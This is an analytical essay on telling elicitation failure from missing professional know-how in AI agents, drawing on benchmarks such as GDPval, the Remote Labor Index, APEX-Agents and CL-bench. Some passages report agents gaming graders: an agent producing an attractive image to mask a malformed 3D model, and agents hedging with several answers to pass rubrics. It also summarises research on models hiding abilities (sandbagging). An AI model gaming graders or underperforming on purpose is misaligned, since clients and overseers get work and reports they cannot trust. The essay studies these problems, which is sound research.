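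| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, untrained | 3.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, after imitation | 83.3% | 10.0% |

The recipe contained a digest of the rules and a shortened example. It made almost no difference to the leading models, which suggests they already had the know-how it described. It helped the untrained Qwen model a little, but training that model to imitate nearly 30,000 examples helped far more. Some of the improvement from training was in basic execution, because the untrained model often broke the required format or ran out of space before finishing.

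Giving the trained model the recipe lowered its success rate from 83.3% to 10.0%. In 27 of the 30 cases, the design failed the check on connections between services. Jeong and Yoon suggest that the model had absorbed the procedure and the written version interfered with it, much as Collins's typists slow down when they follow the rules they learnt from. Alternatively, the longer prompt may have looked unlike anything in the model's training. Replacing the recipe with irrelevant text of the same length and layout would help to separate these explanations, since the text should do as much harm as the recipe only if the second is right.

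## What does it show if the gap closes cheaply?

Suppose somebody adds one sentence to the agent's instructions, "Take care over which month each document belongs to", and the agent then handles late credit notes as well as an experienced bookkeeper. It is tempting to conclude that it knew how to do so all along. The argument has four steps:

1. The intervention contained little of the know-how that the task requires.
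2. With the intervention, the agent did the task as well as an expert.
3. Doing the task that well requires a lot of know-how.
4. Most of the know-how was therefore already in the model.

The third step is easy to forget. If a ten-line program could put every credit note in the right month by reading a reference number, an agent that did the same would not have shown much knowledge of bookkeeping. The argument also assumes that the agent did not get the know-how from the task's files. If it had February's finished accounts, it could copy what the bookkeeper did with February's rebate.

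Experiments on professional work have rarely satisfied both of the first two steps. GDPval's compulsory checks contained little professional know-how, but the new prompt and scaffold improved GPT-5's result by only five points, probably too few to match the professionals. SkillsBench's files and Corecraft's expert-written rubrics supplied far more know-how, yet agents with that help still failed about half the time or more. The closest case is the tutoring guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations. The guide improved GPT-4o's replies almost as much as the experts' own explanation did, but GPT-4o also did the grading.

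### Cheap in which currency?

An intervention can be quick to apply and still contain a great deal of know-how. Each way of counting the cost leaves something out.

| Cost | An apparently cheap intervention | What the cost leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Words of guidance | A one-page skill file | The years of experience behind it |
| Number of examples | Ten finished sets of accounts | How much each set contains |
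| Training compute | An hour of fine-tuning | What the model copied during that hour |
| Expert hours | A skill file that another AI agent refined | The tests and solutions that the agent read, which somebody had to write |

A model can read a one-page file in seconds, though writing it may have taken a whole career's experience. Adding the even shorter sentence "this credit note covers March purchases" fixes the error completely, but it does so by supplying missing information about the case, so the fix is not evidence about the agent's know-how.

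Greenblatt and Roger count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the ability. For example, a researcher testing whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. A page on late credit notes falls between these two prompts, because it states the rule but the agent must still apply it.

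Counting examples works best when each one teaches a single thing. Suppose month-end work rests on 50 equally common conventions, and each example illustrates one of them at random. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* applies a standard calculation to training that, in this case, gives an average of about 225 examples for a learner to see every convention at least once. If a model followed all 50 after ten examples, it must have got at least 40 from somewhere else, unless it could work them out from the other ten. But a finished set of accounts may illustrate dozens of conventions, so ten of those would prove much less.

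Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put prompts, examples and changes to a model's parameters on one scale. They measure a task's complexity by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. This allows them to define how much a model contributes:

information in the model = shortest program without the model − shortest program with it.

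If a small intervention closes the gap, the second length is small. The first length must also be large, which restates the third step of the argument. Researchers can put an upper limit on the second length by finding a program that works, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues consider the first too hard to estimate. Researchers can therefore use the scale to compare interventions, but not yet to measure what a model knows.

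They compress the text in each program using the model itself, so a passage takes few bits if the model could have predicted most of it. A page of standard bookkeeping advice might take very few, but so might a decisive fact. Telling a model which of 12 equally likely months is correct takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. The scale also counts only the finished program, so if an expert rewrote a prompt fifty times, that work adds nothing to the count.

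Vergara-Browne and colleagues find no principled cut-off for how short a program must be, and report the whole trade-off between length and score. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same difficulty in safety testing. There is always another way to improve a model's score, so there is no clear limit to how much elicitation a tester should attempt. It is more useful to say that an intervention closes the gap "cheaply" if it contains far less information than it would take to teach the skill to a model that lacked it.

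### How do known skills respond?

Applying that standard requires a positive control, a model that certainly has the skill but does not show it. Greenblatt and Roger, for example, trained models to withhold a skill, and a few good demonstrations often restored it. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, found that prompts could restore a hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but that only fine-tuning worked on a programming task when they hid the skill by a more resistant method. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that know-how is missing. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, restored full performance with a single correct demonstration, which sometimes also improved models that were hiding nothing.

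That last result is a false alarm for someone trying to catch a model that conceals its abilities. It matters less for telling elicitation failure from missing know-how, because an ordinary model that improves after one demonstration probably had some unused ability too. Still, these controls show only that a hidden skill can return with little effort, and if teaching a new skill took as little effort, they would not rule out that the model had learned something new.

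*Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. It also reports controlled experiments that tie the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. The tasks, which include arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning, are much shorter than closing a company's books, so the ratio may not carry over to professional work. But the direction of the result supports inferring elicitation failure when a gap closes with little training.

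*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the information in a different way, by letting training change only a few of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Changing 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version. Changing thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold no more than 400 characters of plain text, far too little for a manual. But the gap is measured against the same model after full fine-tuning, so a model that closes 95% of it may still be well short of an expert.

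### When is know-how "already in the model"?

A language model gives almost any sequence of words some tiny probability, so it could in principle produce a perfect set of accounts by luck. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose a practical test of which behaviours a model can produce within realistic limits on attempts, search and training. Elicitation makes those behaviours more reliable, while capability creation adds new ones.

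The size of an improvement does not separate the two. In reinforcement learning, developers often penalise a model for departing from its original behaviour. Li and Liu show that the best the model can do under such a penalty is to change the odds between any two answers, A and B, as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp[(reward for A − reward for B) / β],

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives the right answer, A, 1% of the time and the wrong one, B, 99% of the time. If A earns one more point than B and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and the model then gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. The score has gone from almost nothing to almost perfect, although the model could already produce the answer. Had A started at one in a million, the same training would have raised it to only about 2%.

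Demonstrations can go further than this, because they may come from people or stronger models. Li and Liu point out that a model can copy behaviour from such demonstrations that it would rarely or never have produced on its own. A researcher who gets a gain from demonstrations with little effort therefore has to check what the demonstrations contained.

A harder problem arises when the intervention contains just enough information to select a rule. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* describes a learner that has several candidate rules and then sees one example that fits only one of them. Suppose a model could follow any of eight conventions for dating credit notes and assigns them equal probability. The example removes three bits of uncertainty, and the model handles every later note correctly. On the paper's account this is elicitation, since the right rule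 was already among the candidates. But an intelligent newcomer could also list eight possible conventions. A bookkeeper learns on the job which of them accountants follow, and the model got that knowledge from the example.

Step four is therefore too strong for conventions. If a small intervention closes the gap, the model may already have known the convention, or it may have been ready to adopt any convention it was shown. An instruction that favours no convention, such as "take care over which month each document belongs to", separates these cases better than an example does.

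### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of the argument concerns chatbots. A developer first pretrains a model on a vast amount of text, then trains it further (post-training) to make it a useful assistant. In 2023, developers commonly used tens of thousands of examples or more for post-training. For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples. They took three quarters of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote 200 of the others themselves, work they call laborious.

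"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, meaning the training that turns a model into an assistant, mainly teaches it which formats to use with users. Its main evidence was a comparison on 300 prompts, where people rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers helped, while more examples of the same kind did little.

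GPT-4's answer was strictly better in the other 57% of cases, so 1,000 examples brought LIMA close to the leading model of its day without closing the gap. The raters were also crowd workers, who may have been better at judging tone than accuracy. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that training open models to imitate ChatGPT improved their style and how well they followed instructions, but not their factual accuracy, programming or problem solving, and that crowd workers had trouble telling the difference.

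Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, replaced raters with standard tests of mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Scores kept improving along a power law as the number of examples grew, so each doubling brought a similar proportional change. If post-training taught only format, scores should have levelled off after a few examples. Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

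*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to measure superficial knowledge by retraining only a model's final layer. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, this was not enough for mathematical reasoning. They reply that it is an inefficient way to adapt a model, since it neither keeps the program short nor produces high scores. They also see no reason to count knowledge as already present only if the final layer can read it directly.

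Their results partly reconcile the two sides. The pretrained models they tested got between 3% and 30% of school mathematics problems right. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model to 72.2%. Raising it to 78.4% took a program of about 150 kilobytes, and even much longer programs barely improved on that. These lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist. If they are roughly right, the last six points took about 275 times as much information as all the gains before them. Zhou and colleagues were looking at the early gains that a short program can produce, and Raghavendra and colleagues at the later gains that need a much longer one.

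The newest evidence, *Represented but misread* (2026), compares models before and after post-training by intervening on their internal workings. It finds that post-training hardly changes how the models represent a text, as the hypothesis would predict. But post-training did alter early layers and change how the models use the text when given a question, which affected the quality of their judgment. In some models, less of the relevant information reached the point where the model answers after post-training than before. Elicitation failure can therefore be a side effect of training, and a later intervention that removes it may be repairing damage.

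Xiao and colleagues have since applied LIMA's slogan, "less is more", to agents, but their 78 demonstrations contain more than four times as much text as LIMA's 1,000 examples.

### Did the agent really reach the expert level?

The second step of the argument can fail even if an intervention contains almost no know-how. One reason is that researchers often choose tasks because models can do them. Greenblatt and Roger, for example, kept only programming problems that GPT-4 solved, and HiL-Bench's sufficiency check has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher starts with 1,000 professional tasks, keeps the 200 that some model has completed with help, and finds that a short prompt lets an agent do 180 of them. The agent's success rate is 90% on the 200 selected tasks but may be as low as 18% on the original 1,000.

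If an agent failed the 180 tasks without the prompt and did them with it, and the prompt did not supply the know-how they required, then the agent already had that know-how. This holds even though the tasks were selected, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that agents have 90% of a profession's know-how. Researchers would avoid this mistake by choosing the tasks before running any model on them and reporting every task they later dropped.

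An average score can also hide failures on the cases that need the most expertise. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* notes that a rule that improves performance by Δ on a fraction π of cases improves the average by only π × Δ. Suppose 95 of 100 credit notes are routine and five are unusual. An agent with a better prompt gets all the routine ones right and all the unusual ones wrong. A tired bookkeeper gets the unusual ones right but makes careless mistakes on five routine ones. Both score 95%, although only the bookkeeper has the know-how that the unusual notes require.

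The remedy is to have practitioners label the difficult cases in advance and score them separately. If the agent closes the gap on those too, the objection fails. If it closes the gap only on the routine cases, the low-effort intervention still shows that the routine errors came from unused ability.

The agent may also have learnt what the grader rewards. Format is the usual explanation, because models learn it from very few examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* warns that this produces a burst of improvement early in training that looks like a gain in ability, and recommends scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. In professional work, format is harder to separate from substance. If a client cannot read a slide, fixing the layout closes a real part of the gap, though not one that required much professional judgment.

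Using a second set of graders offers some protection against mistaking a higher score for better work. Practitioners who didn't help write the prompt or the training criteria could judge the work without knowing how the agent produced it, and say which decisions they would change. If the original score improves but those decisions are as bad as before, the gain came from pleasing the original grader.

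### Why transfer strengthens the argument

The first step is the hardest to establish, because almost any useful help contains some know-how. Testing the agent in a field the intervention did not cover avoids much of this problem. A page about credit notes may teach an agent some accounting, but it contains nothing about drafting leases. If the agent's leases also reach a solicitor's standard, the legal know-how must have come from the model, and the page must have brought out some general habit, such as checking which document takes precedence.

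Some experiments have partly shown this result. Training a model to ask about gaps in database tasks also improved its questions about software, and training in Corecraft's computer shop raised scores on unrelated applications. Zhou and colleagues rated 20 of LIMA's answers to prompts unlike anything in its training examples. They judged 45% excellent and 20% failures, compared with 50% and 12% in their main sample of 50. None of these experiments showed an agent reaching expert level in the new field, so they suggest that the models have some know-how there but don't show how much.

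Testing nearby fields can mislead, because the agent may only be extending a rule it has been taught. A sharper test uses a case where the rule gives the wrong answer. Some small businesses use cash accounting, which records money when it moves. For such a client, a rebate paid in April on March purchases belongs in April. An agent that had only learnt to move late credit notes back a month would put it in March. If an agent had seen only examples like the wholesaler's rebate, but booked that rebate in March and this client's in April, it would have shown that it knew both conventions and when each applies.

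A lack of transfer is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than transfer is of elicitation failure. The agent may know how to draft a lease but apply its new care only to documents that look like accounts.

### What would it say about learning from text?

Suppose an agent passed all these tests, with a general reminder, difficult cases, independent graders and success in untouched fields. The know-how must then have come from the model's training. If that training consisted of ordinary writing, the result would bear on what Polanyi and Ryle thought writing could do.

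Few texts state that bookkeepers check early-April documents for March costs, but many show them doing it, in worked accounts, forum threads and emails that correct a colleague's mistake. A model trained to predict the next word of such a thread does better if it can anticipate what the bookkeeper will ask. Training gives it a vast number of these small exercises, which is closer to practice in Ryle's sense than to reading a rulebook. If the gap closes with little effort, that would support the view that writing conveys more practical judgment than its explicit rules contain. Polanyi could accept this, since he thought that pupils discover for themselves what a teacher cannot say. The result would count more heavily against the assumption that a skill nobody has written down must be absent from what people have written.

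The models that companies sell are a poor test of this claim, because many have also trained on tasks and examples that developers paid experts to produce. A convention that is "already in the model" may have come from a rubric an accountant recently wrote for training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues had a small version of this problem. Their post-trained models needed very little help with mathematics and instruction following, but post-training had included the training data for both tests. A cleaner experiment would take a model whose developer has published its training data, use the version from before post-training, and measure how much help it needs with a convention that the data illustrates but never states.

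The evidence also comes mostly from work with checkable answers, such as mathematics, translation and programming. A researcher can test whether an agent books rebates correctly by comparing its entries with the right ones. It is much harder to establish whether the agent has also learned from text how much to explain to a nervous client, because a fluent reply can look like good judgment to anyone who does not know the client.

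## What does it show if the gap stays open?

If the wholesaler's agent still puts late credit notes in the wrong month after a reminder to take care, access to the supplier agreements, permission to ask the owner and a page of bookkeeping advice, it may lack know-how that nobody has managed to write down. But this is weaker evidence than a success would have been. A success would have proved that a working prompt exists, but after a failure, a better prompt or more training might still work.

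Failures add up if the interventions are unlike each other. To use invented numbers, suppose the agent is equally likely to have the know-how without using it or to lack it altogether. Each intervention fails 40% of the time in the first case and 95% of the time in the second. One failure lowers the probability that the agent has the know-how from 50% to about 30%. Three independent failures lower it to

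0.4³ / (0.4³ + 0.95³) = 0.064 / 0.921 = 7%.

Three rewordings of the same reminder are not independent. If they always succeed or fail together, three failures are no more informative than one, and the probability stays at 30%. A reminder, a worked example and a round of reinforcement learning have much less in common, so it is stronger evidence if all three fail.

### What makes a failure informative?

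A researcher should also check whether more of the same help would have worked. If the score is still rising after 40 worked examples, it is too early to call the intervention a failure. A flat curve is more informative, but only about that one kind of help. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which updates the Remote Labor Index results, describes agents that overrated their own work and rarely reviewed it critically. A bigger budget does little if an agent declares its work finished too early. The Center added a second agent that inspects each deliverable as a demanding client would, and found that extra budget then led to better work. Someone who had only raised the budget might have mistaken the plateau for the agents' limit.

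Experienced professionals and bright newcomers should attempt the task with the same materials as the agent. If experienced bookkeepers also get the credit notes wrong, something is missing from the files. If they succeed where the newcomers fail, the difference is probably professional know-how, and an agent that makes the newcomers' mistakes probably lacks it too. The Remote Labor Index provides part of this comparison but lacks a group of newcomers. Freelancers produced a professional version of every project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains that the benchmark excludes work requiring direct client contact, so the freelancers should not have depended on conversations that the agents never had.

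The remaining errors should also cluster at steps that call for judgment. If an agent fails only where a supplier's wording conflicts with that supplier's usual practice, it lacks something more specific than the care that would prevent random mistakes. Here too, practitioners should label the judgment calls in advance, because almost any mistake can look like poor judgment afterwards.

### Other explanations for a lasting gap

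An agent may know how to do every part of a long job and still fail to complete it. If it gets each of 50 steps right 98% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result, it completes 36% of jobs. To test for this, a researcher can split the job into pieces and start the agent on each piece with correct results from the earlier ones. An agent that struggles only with the length of the job should now do well, while an agent that lacks know-how should keep failing at the same pieces.

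Project length does not seem to explain the failures on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or slightly higher for projects that had taken professionals longer. The models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, yet they take only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. But human hours are only a rough guide to how many steps an agent needs, so cutting the projects into pieces would be a better test.

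The task may be defective. APEX-Agents, the benchmark for bankers', consultants' and lawyers' work, belongs to Mercor, which also sells training data. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes three audits by Mercor's experts. The first two aimed to give each task a single, well-specified answer. The researchers added missing details to the project's emails, spreadsheets and documents, and the third audit checked that these additions were fair. Scores rose overall, so some of the earlier gap probably came from the tasks rather than the agents. FinSkillBench may have a milder version of this problem, since its answers depend on particular calculation methods.

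Clearer tasks also make it easier to see why agents fail. Bennett and colleagues told the agents that the project files, including messages, contained useful background. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of runs, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol in only about 15%. When Kimi K3 did search, its success rate on a task was 29.7% higher, though that may overstate the benefit because the agent chose when to search. Still, when an agent fails without looking for information it had access to, its failure is little evidence of missing know-how, even after an explicit hint.

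Disagreement among graders can also keep a gap open. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. If practitioners disagree about an agent's work as often as they disagree about each other's, there is no settled standard that the agent is failing to meet. Having several practitioners grade the same unlabelled mixture of human and AI work would test this.

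A different problem is that automated graders can accept work that people would reject. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted its threshold to match the human verdicts on older models. When it tried the judge on newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. Catching this requires opening and inspecting the 3D model, which the judge could not do reliably.

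A developer who used that judge to score training attempts would be rewarding fake pictures. Training cannot teach a standard that the reward leaves out, and it may teach the opposite. APEX-Agents' original rubrics checked only whether an answer included the correct information, so an agent could list several answers and pass if one of them was right. Bennett and colleagues call this "scattergunning". A banker who values a company for a buyout usually commits to either the median or the mean of the comparable figures, not both. Training on such rubrics would discourage an agent from making the choice the profession expects, and more training would strengthen the habit of giving both figures.

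Bennett and colleagues changed the grading to give no credit for hedged answers and told the agents so. Some older models hedged anyway and lost more than 20% of their score, while newer ones generally lost nothing. To check whether a reward omits something, a developer can ask practitioners why they reject a trained agent's work, add any reasons missing from the training criteria, and retrain. If the practitioners can't put a reason into words, they can pick the better piece from pairs of finished work, and the developer can train on their choices. If the agent improves after either change, it was able to learn the standard but had not learned it from the original training.

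### CL-bench: failing to use what is on the page

A page of advice can fail because the missing know-how does not fit on a page, or because the agent does not properly use what it reads. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models misuse knowledge that is entirely on the page. Experts wrote 500 sets of background material, called contexts, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. One context sets out the legal system of a fictional country, with its principles and past cases, and the model has to decide new cases. Others contain product manuals, the rules of invented games or data from experiments.

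Dou and colleagues wanted material that models could not already know, so the experts invented it, altered real facts or chose obscure and very recent sources. The prompt contains everything the model needs, so it does not have to search. To check that the contexts were necessary, they also tested a model without them, and it solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

Ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, and its successor GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%. But the grading is strict, since an answer has to meet every criterion and each task has 16.6 on average. A model that met each criterion independently 90% of the time would pass a task with that many criteria only about 17% of the time. Real criteria are not independent, but the calculation shows that models could score low even if they use most of what they read.

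Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by cause, allowing several causes for one answer. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant parts of the context in 55.3% of its failures, misused them in 61.5% and broke the required format in 35.3%. Higher-scoring models tended to ignore context less often, but every model misused it in at least 60% of its failures. Ignoring a rule looks more like elicitation failure, because the model may need only a reminder to consult it. A model that consults the rule but applies it wrongly is closer to the soldier in Ryle's example, who accepts Clausewitz's principles but is not competent to apply them.

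One failure combines the two. A user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind, and told the model to skip the safety checks with a command that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the drone software's manual in its context, noticed that the command was not in the manual and refused to use it. But the safe alternative it offered left out the compulsory request for airspace, even though its explanation mentioned a related error code, and did not specify which drone should fly or where. The model had evidently read the manual but did not turn it into a complete procedure.

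CL-bench also offers some evidence that errors cluster around judgment. In one group of legal tasks, the model finds and applies explicit provisions, as in a reference manual. Every model solved more than 29% of these, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. In a second group, the model has to identify the parties in a complicated situation, weigh the evidence and reach a professional conclusion. Models did much worse on these, by more than 25 percentage points for Qwen 3 Max. Dou and colleagues attribute this to the kind of knowledge involved. But the two groups also use different contexts, so a cleaner comparison would draw both a rule question and a judgment question from the same case file.

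Several kinds of extra help have so far made little difference. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score by 2.5 points, while more effort left GPT-5.2's score unchanged or lower in some fields. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve existing methods for improving models' use of context gave only limited gains over putting the whole context in the prompt. It also examines about 17,500 items from specifications of what an answer needs. Of these, 95.5% could be traced to the task or its context, mostly to explicit statements, and only 0.4% could not be derived from either. If those specifications match what the graders check, missing information explains very few of the failures.

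The pattern meets some of the conditions for an informative failure, but it suggests that the model lacks skill in applying new material, not unwritten knowledge. Models often fail even when experts have written everything down, so a failure after reading a skill file does not show that the file left out something tacit. A control could supply an arbitrary but fully stated convention of similar length and complexity. If the agent follows the arbitrary convention and still fails at the professional one, a general weakness at using written material is a less likely explanation.

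*CLBench-V* (2026), a related benchmark that adds documents, charts and photographs, divides its tasks into three levels to locate such failures. The model has to find evidence in the context at the first level, apply new information at the second, and learn new knowledge and use it elsewhere at the third, which is the hardest. A model that succeeds only at the first level can evidently read the material, so better access to the same documents is unlikely to help.

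### What happens when a new model arrives?

Each new general-purpose model provides a natural experiment. If an old model fails a set of tasks despite every intervention, and a new one succeeds with the same requests and files, the tasks did not depend on one firm's unwritten facts. Nobody gave those facts to the new model, so whatever the old model lacked could be learned from general training.

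Scores on three sets of professional tasks, including GDPval, have risen quickly. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports GDPval's score at launch, and Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) reports its latest. Mazeika and colleagues and Vidgen and colleagues published the first results for the other two sets.

| Benchmark and measure | At launch | Later, on the same tasks |
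|---|---|---|
| GDPval: work as good as or better than a professional's | 47.6% (September 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index: work a client would accept | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (mid-2026), 41.3% (November 2026) |
| APEX-Agents: tasks completed on one try | 24.0% (January 2026) | 30% (February 2026), 43.5% (mid-2026) |

The GDPval gap has closed, at least on average. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with professionals, tied 14% and lost 26%. In 2025, a better prompt and scaffold had added only five points to GPT-5's win rate. It would have been wrong to attribute the rest of the gap on these tasks to tacit knowledge that models could not acquire, because newer models closed it within months. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, has since run newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra on GDPval's tasks. But as Brand and Burnham point out, it compares models only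 with each other, so its results don't show how far ahead of professionals they now are.

Anthropic reported the latest Remote Labor Index figure for its own model, Claude Fable 5.2. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Anthropic's comparison put its Opus 5.5 at about 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. AI models still fail most of the projects, but a year earlier they failed almost all of them.

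Some of that rise came from changes to the set-up. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the first runs had one hour in total and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety now gives agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and the reviewing agent. A longer time limit and better software did not achieve much by themselves, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and scored only 4%. The cleanest comparison is between two models that used the same scaffold and applications in the later set-up. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of projects and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, but the Center raised it because the model costs more to run.

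APEX-Agents is harder to follow over time. Mercor announced a score of 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but later named Claude Opus 5 the new leader with 43.5% in *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. Between the two announcements, Mercor began removing the scores of models that hedged their answers, which probably explains how a lower score took the lead. Artificial Analysis reports 59.1% for Qwen4 Max in its own run of the benchmark, which may include credit for hedging. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* reports 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon on the revised version. The revision kept only 80 tasks for each profession and rewrote many of them, so most of the jump from the January scores cannot be confidently credited to the models.

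A newer model may also have trained on very similar work. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises more than 50,000 tasks for licence, built by the same network of experts. APEX-Agents' original 480 tasks and 220 of GDPval's are public. The Remote Labor Index is less exposed because 230 of its 240 projects are private. Its rise is therefore better evidence of general improvement. Hindsight can also help a newer model. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval's tasks are set at a moment that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

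Even a clean improvement does not show why the older model failed. It might have lacked know-how that the newer one learnt, or had the same know-how but used it less reliably. Asking the older model about each decision it got wrong, separately from the full task, would help to distinguish these explanations. The tasks that every successive model fails are the most important to examine. If practitioners can do them from the same files and agree on the answers, these tasks are the best candidates for requiring know-how that general training does not supply.

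### Does a model have to join the community?

Collins's account of collective tacit knowledge gives the strongest reason to expect that models will remain unable to do some of those tasks. People learn a group's standards by taking part in it, and those standards shift as members deal with new cases. A language model has read much of what such groups write but has never belonged to one. On this view, a model may reproduce the judgments a group has already recorded and still misjudge a new case that the record doesn't cover.

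If the argument is right, agents should keep failing where the right answer depends on what a particular office currently accepts, such as how large a discrepancy it lets pass in a slow month. Skill files and newer models should help little. New staff should make the same mistakes at first and improve over some months of working there, even if nobody writes the standard down.

The best reply accepts that taking part matters but denies that only people can do it. A remote bookkeeper who never meets her colleagues can still pick up the firm's standards from messages, comments on her drafts and the occasional complaint, and an agent could receive all of these too. Collins himself has argued that an outsider can learn to talk and judge like a specialist through long conversation with specialists, without practising the specialism. A defender of Collins's original argument can answer that the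 bookkeeper and the outsider both grew up in a human society and brought a great deal with them, whereas the agent starts from text. That seems right, but it leaves open whether text and correction together can make up the difference.

The Remote Labor Index is relevant because it uses a social standard. Its evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work, much as a master baker judges how far a loaf may fall short of the ideal. Models now produce acceptable work on a large minority of projects, but an agent can do that by working well, without knowing the minimum a client would accept.

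The Center for AI Safety's automated judge had to draw that line itself, and it overrated the newer models by a factor of two to three. It still ranked the models in almost the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90), so it could tell better work from worse but misjudged what was good enough. We would expect this pattern if Collins is right. The Center's own explanation is that the judge could not operate the professional software well enough to inspect the work. Giving the judge views of each project prepared by a person would test this. If it still overrated the models, poor software skills could not fully explain the error.

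Rising benchmark scores are weak evidence that agents have learnt the standards of a particular office. Brand and Burnham note that all three benchmarks give the agent a single request with no discussion, and separate the work from a company's general policies, processes and strategy. A direct test would place two agents in a firm for six months. One would receive the everyday corrections that a new recruit gets and keep a record of them, while the other would see only the finished files. Both would then face new judgment calls alongside recruits who started on the same day. If the corrected agent kept pace with the recruits and the other did not, Collins would be right that the standards are learnt by taking part, but a machine would have done so too. If the recruits learnt the standards and neither agent did, that would be much better evidence that the agents lack the knowledge than any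 failed prompt.
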